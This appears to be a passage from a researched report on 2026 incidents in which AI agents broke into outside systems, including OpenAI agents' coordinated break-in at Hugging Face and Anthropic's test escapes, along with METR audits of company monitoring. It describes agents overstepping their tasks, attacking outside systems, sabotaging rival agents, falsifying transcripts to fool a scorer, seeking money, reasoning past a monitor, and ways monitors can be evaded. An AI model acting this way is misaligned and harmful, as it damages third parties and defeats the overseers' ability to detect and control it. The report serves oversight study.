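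Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping their rivals' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic describes this as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". The malware consisted of scripts, though, and Anthropic reports no case in which an agent copied its own model. The experiment is relevant to replication because the agents released self-copying software that nobody had asked for.

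Nobody had asked the agents for sabotage either, but the set-up made conflict almost certain, because their orders were incompatible and they had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, so people do sometimes create such conflicts by accident.

In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original instructions. The more capable agents were better at ending the conflict but also quicker to use force, and some agents running on the Mythos models locked their rivals out before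 making peace.

### A means or an end?

A model might copy itself as a by-product of pursuing a task hard, or because copying is a lasting aim it has regardless of the task. If copying is a by-product, it should stop when the task is finished or when it no longer helps, whereas a lasting aim should also appear in unrelated tasks and persist even when it gets in the way of the work.

The tests fit better with the view that copying is a by-product of pursuing another goal. Zhang and colleagues' agents were repairing a service, the Fudan agents were trying to finish a task, and Anthropic's were trying to deliver a program. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have mainly sought information about how their evaluation was scored. An agent that aimed to survive or spread would have had little reason to give up a machine it already controlled, as some of the Mythos agents did.

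Overuse is harder to explain this way, because the extra copies did not help with the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents may have kept copying because they were unsure whether they had finished. In the overload setting, both Qwen3 models overused less often when they reasoned first, one in 5 trials instead of 7 and the other in 8 instead of 10. But these differences are small, and under threat of removal the larger model overused more often with reasoning than without it.

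If overstepping is a by-product of training models to pursue tasks, developers should be able to reduce it by changing that training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an overstepping rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Such a large drop between successive models suggests that the tendency is not fixed. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model that passes could still overstep in other situations.

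None of these experiments was well suited to finding a lasting aim, because they were short and usually ended with the task, before they could show what an agent would do afterwards. Training can give a model an aim that carries over from one task to the next. Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model in environments where it could earn reward by cheating. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in simulated tests the model broke out of its confined environment, stole login details and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was seeking reward rather than copies of itself, but a model that seeks reward in every task could have a reason to copy itself in many of them.

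An agent that copies itself only as a by-product of its task could also keep doing so for a long time, because some tasks never end. An agent told to keep a service available, for example, has a reason to replace its copies whenever something removes them. If its owner stopped paying attention, it would behave much like an agent that wanted to survive, and defenders would have just as much trouble removing it.

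## Incidents of 2026 in which agents entered outside systems

The incidents of 2026 were accidents, whereas researchers had arranged all the tests of propensity described so far, including the temptations in them. AI companies were measuring how well their models could hack. They thought they had closed off the test environments, but agents got into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

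The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published a long account of it on 26 August, and so did Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

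### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and use it to get a secret code from a target machine. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from such work, to measure their full ability. On 7 and 8 July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

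OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack in the prescribed way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget tended to keep looking for another way to pass. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used that service to leave a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

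Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Most of what followed was an attempt to fool that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have had a perfect score at once.

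### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some agents tried to find records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face, because those records might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found and shared login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 agents took part over the whole attack.

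The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Failures did little to slow the agents, because others were always trying something else. Forlini also quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent ran destructive cloud commands only as simulations.

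Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, based on their reasoning. The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 agents, and to find solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The difference matters little here, because understanding the scorer and finding solutions were both ways to pass the test.

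Neither account describes an agent that tried to copy its own model. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help other agents. One agent pressed a hesitant volunteer by arguing that its own score was already lost, while the experiment "saves hundreds". Such sacrifices fit the view that agents overstep as a by-product of pursuing a task, though many of these agents had come to treat everyone else's tasks as part of their own.

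In the transcripts, agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is evidence against Forlini's suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. A few agents held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

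### Coordination without a human

Hundreds of agents divided up the work with no person directing them. The agent that started the message board was running low on budget by the next morning, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then directed hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had taken on work that derived from the new agent's assignments.

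An aim therefore outlasted the agent that first pursued it, which the scenario also requires. Agents passed it on through written notes, and the first handover happened in less than half a day. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

The agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment had coordinated much worse than OpenAI's. Hacking is probably easier to divide up and check than game design, and OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate. Even so, OpenAI's agents overwrote each other's work, set off false alarms and impersonated each other by mistake. They eventually began signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

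### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the shared service since May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing so and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

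Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

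Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security signals. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The median time to detect an intruder is much longer, at ten days. But the agents produced a lot of detectable activity, and Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most companies. It has since changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

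The attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Its largest single setback came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process, which they do not identify, ended the runs, so this setback also seems to have been an accident.

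On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a new alert, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and learned that it had already done so while responding to its own attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers and a week after they lost access. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

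If the agents had been running on hardware outside OpenAI's control, the company's alerts would not have helped, and the victims would have had to notice the attacks themselves. Hugging Face did notice on its own, but it is only one victim, and an unusually well-equipped one, and it could not trace the attack to its source without OpenAI.

### 19 July on OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI learned what had happened through an alert about a different episode. On 19 July, agents in the research environment took full control of a machine that ran the shared software service, then moved into connected systems. The same day, in a separate run, agents based on another internal model found login credentials that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator control of the service.

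By that afternoon, agents had administrator control of a whole cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They had also set up network connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal systems to the internet. One agent was still working on its assignment and, according to OpenAI's timeline, captured its secret code at 17:34 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later, five and a half hours after the alert.

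Stopping everything took much longer, even though OpenAI controlled all of the hardware and was using every team it had. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too.

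The events of 19 July also showed that removing agents does not remove what they have left behind. The agents of early July had stopped running, but their notes and login material gave later agents a head start. Some agents launched after 13 July also rediscovered the message board and adopted the signing system. In the growth formula, a lost copy leaves nothing behind, but real losses may be less complete. A defender who deletes every copy but misses the stored material could face a faster second outbreak.

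The public account of this episode comes only from OpenAI. The company had set 13 July as the last day Wijk and colleagues could investigate.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. All happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, Claude was given a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it, and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it with access. The four incidents comprised seven runs, because one incident included four runs in which the same model attacked the same company. Each run involved a single agent, which worked actively for about 10 to 34 hours.

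In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Earlier in the run, it had looked for money to pay for a phone number by trying login details for payment companies and searching for cryptocurrency, but had found none. Autonomous replication would require getting money, and the model failed at that step. This was a single attempt, but it is a rare example of a model looking for money in the real world without anybody asking it to.

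Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the two had similar names. It recognised that the company was real but assumed attacking it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided it was a complete replica, and broke into several outside accounts. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

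In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models were reckless about possible harm and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

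Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they did, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic is judging its own models, but its second assessment was harsher than its first, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its assessment. METR has also agreed to investigate all four incidents.

A reckless AI system could carry out this scenario without being hostile or concealing its actions. A model whose reasoning leads it to conclude that its victims are not real could do damage for as long as its task lasts. This reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor the model. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Other safeguards, including those on Anthropic's public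 models, would have blocked the incident.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. A Meta model hacked one company (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google's Gemini hacked three (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers' models have entered real systems during tests, so the lapses were not unique to one company's culture or training methods.

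### Searching 481 million transcripts

Nobody at Anthropic noticed its incidents as they happened. The company found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. It found the January incident among them.

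It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe or worse.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain many more incidents of the same kind, but weaker evidence about other kinds. An incident that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second pass. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, whose reasoning had already persuaded one monitor. That weakness did not stop the second pass from catching the Mythos 5 incident, the one case where anyone can check, but by then Anthropic knew what it was looking for.

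### How the incidents compare with the scenario

| Part of the scenario | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to outside systems | Happened: Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | Happened in all four |
| Coordination between agents | Happened: about 1,200 agents exchanged messages | Did not happen: each agent worked alone |
| Movement between machines | Happened: agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers | Happened with Mythos 5: 15 outside systems installed its package |
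| Copying of weights | None reported; not publicly known whether agents could have reached them | None reported |
| Self-sustaining computing power | Did not happen: the models depended on OpenAI's computers | Did not happen: Mythos 5 looked for money and found none |
| Persistence after shutdown | Partly: later agents reused what earlier ones had left | None reported |
| Harm done | Stolen data and login details, servers rebuilt; cost not publicly known | Data copied and deleted, systems compromised; cost not publicly known |

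In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke in, and at OpenAI they also broke out, but none made a full escape. Only commands and small programs moved from machine to machine, while the models stayed on their developers' computers.

The missing rows cover behaviours that would make a rogue population hard to remove. Their absence from these incidents is only modest evidence that the models were incapable of them. An agent trying to pass a test has no obvious use for a copy of its own weights, and neither company describes an agent trying to make one. On 19 July, agents had administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI mentions model weights only when it describes securing them afterwards, so outsiders can't tell how close the agents were to them.

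The incidents caused real harm, but far less than either published threshold for a catastrophe. No one has reported an injury. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with the public models and datasets that many other organisations download. The agents did not try to cause damage for its own sake. A population of agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done much worse, though any estimate of how much worse would be a guess.

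### How often, and what nobody found

The incidents show, as laboratory tests could not, that some current models will enter strangers' systems without being told to when they have a hard task and a way out of their test environment, and that monitoring at good companies can miss this for days or months. Critics such as Misra are right that the conditions were unusual, since safeguards were off and the models had been told to hack. OpenAI found in early experiments that its ordinary harness and instructions cut the tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym to less than 1% of its former level. These protections help with products but help less inside AI companies, where research often runs without them and the newest models appear first.

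The frequency of such incidents is much harder to estimate, because it depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search, or about one in 23,500. All seven runs among 481 million transcripts come to about one in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower. Yet when Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At OpenAI, only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents found the message board, but nearly all of those active on it during the attack joined in. The behaviour seems to be rare mainly because agents rarely encounter the circumstances that lead to it. Those circumstances will become more common if companies give agents longer tasks and wider access, even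 if the models stay the same.

Calculating a proper incident rate would require companies to record incidents consistently, which METR has asked them to do. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of further incidents in audits inside the major AI companies.

Even a known incident is hard to reconstruct. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues, roughly 285 of them, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, they learned that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the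 agents it was examining. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note.

People could piece these incidents together largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning in fairly plain language and made little effort to hide. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". An agent that tried to avoid notice would be much less likely to appear in these records, so the known incidents are a poor guide to how many incidents, if any, have involved such agents.

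## Audits of oversight inside AI companies

OpenAI could end the July runs because its agents depended on its computers. Those computers would also be the easiest place for a rogue deployment to start. Inside the company that trained the model, the weights and the hardware to run them are on the same network, and so many agents work there that one more might not stand out. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff rely heavily on an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one critic's list of complaints about the company, which includes the figure that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

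Inside a company, the copying rate b in the growth formula could be very high until the cluster is full, because starting another copy takes an ordinary computing job instead of a break-in. But the removal rate d can rise just as quickly, because the company owns every machine and can remove any copy it knows about. The outcome depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the copies. A few unnoticed copies would not be a catastrophe in themselves, but they could send the weights outside the company or plant flaws that make later sabotage easier.

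### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied what agents could get away with inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March 2026. Wijk and Cotra, who later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, led the work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used and monitored agents. METR ran six benchmarks and set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents from public documents and the companies, and rated each by how far the agent had overstepped and how much it had tried to conceal.

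David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks working inside Anthropic. He played the part of a hostile Claude and tried to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. Wiblin (2026), who presented the findings for the 80,000 Hours podcast, groups them by motive, opportunity and means.

METR found that agents with hard tasks have a mundane motive to seek more computing power, because companies train them to finish tasks but usually limit their computing budgets. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the answers, then went online and found somebody offering a different model for free. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had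 taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This fits the earlier tests, in which agents overstepped as a by-product of pursuing a task.

An agent could often do whatever the employee it worked for could do, and the companies' monitoring varied in quality. It could obtain roughly as much computing power as that employee, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from a casual check. At Anthropic, Rein found that an agent might be able to use enough computing power without being monitored to run about one copy of a frontier model.

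METR concluded that agents at all four companies could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment. Nobody had observed one, and METR based this conclusion on separate evidence for each part of the claim. Only Anthropic had a tester inside the company, so the evidence on opportunity at the other three came mainly from what they told METR.

### Why a large deployment would have failed

METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a sizable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

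Anthropic's monitoring did not have a high chance of catching any particular bad action, but an agent would need many actions to achieve much. For example, if each suspicious action had a 2% chance of prompting somebody to investigate (an invented figure), 100 such actions would have about an 87% chance of prompting at least one investigation. Rein estimated that a hostile Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most, and that Anthropic could then find and undo most of what it had done.

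The agents were also bad at deception. They disguised commands in ways that drew attention, and their justifications were incoherent. Rein compiled 16 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring that worked and 16 that did not, and the company's best internal models did about as well as chance at telling them apart. With 32 items, a model that was right 60% of the time would be hard to distinguish from one that guessed, so the models may have had some skill. But choosing from a list is easier than inventing a strategy. The agents were poor at earning money too. Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much as it could, and in four runs it made nothing.

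Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thought current models would find this very hard because they have to work out their plans in writing, where a monitor can read them. Monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been reading his notes too. So in early 2026 the main protection was the models' lack of judgement and inability to plan in private, rather than the strength of the companies' defences. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

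The July runs at OpenAI were an unplanned test of oversight, though the company had launched them itself and the agents barely tried to hide. OpenAI regained control, but its staff had noticed the agents' messages more than a month before the people responsible understood them. Rein's estimate of "days or weeks" was for a different company, but it looks more realistic as the time until someone notices something odd than as the time until the company understands it.

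### Four kinds of gap

The oversight gaps made public so far fall into four broad kinds, and none is peculiar to one company.

Staff commonly let an agent use all of their own access and act without asking before each step, because it gets more done that way. A company can limit this access by giving agents their own accounts, which reach only what the task needs. It can also require a second approval for sensitive actions. According to Wiblin, as of May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two users to approve access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and he knew of none at Meta. Extending the rule to other actions that are hard to reverse would slow work down, and it would help only if the second approver were a person who read the request.

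Rein found that some computing jobs at Anthropic run outside the monitoring of agents. In August the company disclosed a case of its own, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists as unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR estimated in October that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. That leaves 6% to 25% that was not eligible.

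The effect of such a gap depends on which actions the monitors miss. With the 2% figure above, if they miss a random 15% of actions, the chance that at least one of 100 actions prompts an investigation falls only from 87% to 82%. If the missing 15% is all of one kind of job, an agent doing that job might never set off an alert. A company can fix this by comparing everything running on its cluster with a list of approved jobs, each with a named owner. It can use its own hardware and billing records to do this, but nobody has equivalent records for the whole internet.

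The automated monitors are unreliable. A monitor is usually another language model, often from the same company, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions and alerts a person if they look suspicious. Rein found one weakness that Anthropic fixed within a day, but he suspected that about 5 to 20 other basic ones remained. It is also odd to rely on one of a company's models to monitor another if the worry is that the models can't be trusted. Companies can test a monitor by planting made-up cases of misbehaviour among the real work and counting how many it misses, but this measures only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. One of Anthropic's monitors was later misled by a model's sincere argument that its victims were imaginary, and few people would have planted a case like that.

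The last kind of gap is records that nobody examines. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the records of its January incident went unexamined until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a longer lapse in a different area, in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. To close this gap, a company needs people assigned to read samples of the records and check that safeguards are switched on, with the authority to stop a run. The records also need protection, since OpenAI's agents have already falsified some of their transcripts. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should secure the tools that record and display agents' work as carefully as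 any critical system, and treat whatever an agent writes as possibly false.

### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

In August Anthropic published its own assessment, covering models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". Misalignment means that a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent hacking incidents.

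Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. A third is that safeguards would probably contain milder misalignment, but Anthropic claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is severe and pervasive. Its argument about the most dangerous kind of model therefore depends heavily on the evidence that no such model exists.

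METR doubted that evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They thought the report's case fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

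The last point matters because it affects how much we can infer from good test results. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of a severe hidden flaw, and that 90% of sound models pass the tests. If only 10% of flawed models also pass, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1%. If 70% of flawed models pass, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so we can't conclude much from even a long list of passed tests.

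A verdict based on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. METR published the review on 20 October, 97 days after the end of the period it covered. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grew by about 85% in those 97 days.

Anthropic concedes some of this, acknowledging in its report that its models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it accepted that its incidents reflected faults in its models as well as in its security, and described changes it had made during August. Anthropic has used the models without waiting for perfect methods, and in METR's view this did not create a high risk with the July models. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic would know if the risk became high.

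### Later audits and their terms

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

The terms have since changed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in its offices, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some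 of the evidence about its safety would help malicious actors or competitors if it were public, so the company shows it to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

The first results under the new terms, on 5 November, showed how much this right to redact can matter. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is relevant here because faster research would let models sooner do what they failed at in the spring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had judged that AI was not yet doubling the pace of progress, though with less confidence than before.

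METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the more detailed of the two documents. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers have to trust METR's reading of it. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

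OpenAI let METR examine its internal monitoring in a pilot that autumn. METR tried to estimate how much agent activity the system covered and whether agents could, in principle, disable or evade it. It found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions. OpenAI replied that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this. It is discouraging that OpenAI still had such weaknesses three months after the Hugging Face attack, but the pilot found them before any agent is known to have used them.

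### What an audit can establish

An audit can prove that a gap exists much more easily than it can prove that none remain. Rein needed to get past a monitor only once to show that it could be done, but ruling out any remaining gaps would take far more than three weeks of work by one person.

Some findings also depend on trusting the company. METR's confidence that monitors could read the models' plans depended partly on private details of how the models were built, and on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. METR could check this information only indirectly, for example by testing how well the models did on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning. An evaluator working inside a company can check more, but still has to know what to ask for.

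monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose making the company's promises specific enough to test. A developer would claim, for example, that its monitors cover every internal use of its models, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Outside evaluators would then try to refute each claim separately. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. A claim of full coverage would have failed at once against METR's figure of 75% to 94%, which is a good argument for this approach.

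People disagree about whether METR is the right body to do this work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

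Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of the supervisors that regulators place in banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. A company can send METR away, and METR can't order it to stop using a model. The charge of dependence fits METR's record less well. METR has publicly called one company's safety case inadequate and another's monitoring leaky, and both companies let it in again or kept working with it. Its ties to companies might have more effect on which questions it doesn't ask, and that is difficult for outsiders to judge. Having more evaluators would help. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

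Audits will also have to keep up with the models. METR plans to repeat its study about every six months, and at the recent pace the time horizon would roughly triple between rounds. One basis of the May findings may already be weaker. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening in the models it tests before release. If models do more of their planning where monitors can't read it, Rein's unmonitored notes would show more accurately what a hostile model could do.

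All of these audits were voluntary. The May study covered four American companies that agreed to participate, and it contains no evidence about xAI, DeepSeek or any other developer that did not take part.

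## Oversight of cloud computing, open-weight models and home devices

Inside an AI company, one organisation owns the machines, keeps the logs and can read what its models write. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that also inspects the internal activity of the company's most capable models at every token while they train or take tests with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

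Nobody sees everything a copy of an AI does when it runs outside its maker's systems. A hosting company, a site's electrician and an internet provider might each see a small part of what it does, but most of them have no duty to look.

### Rented servers

A hosting company knows the name and payment details a customer gave, how many machines the customer rents, how heavily those machines are used and how much data they send and receive. It does not normally look inside the machines, and customers with confidential data would object if it did. To the company, a rogue copy that pays its bills looks much like a small business running a chatbot. At the higher rental price quoted earlier, a copy on one A100 would cost about $17,500 a year, which is unremarkable for a cloud customer. The company is therefore most likely to notice the copy for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a stolen payment card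 or a complaint from someone the copy has attacked.

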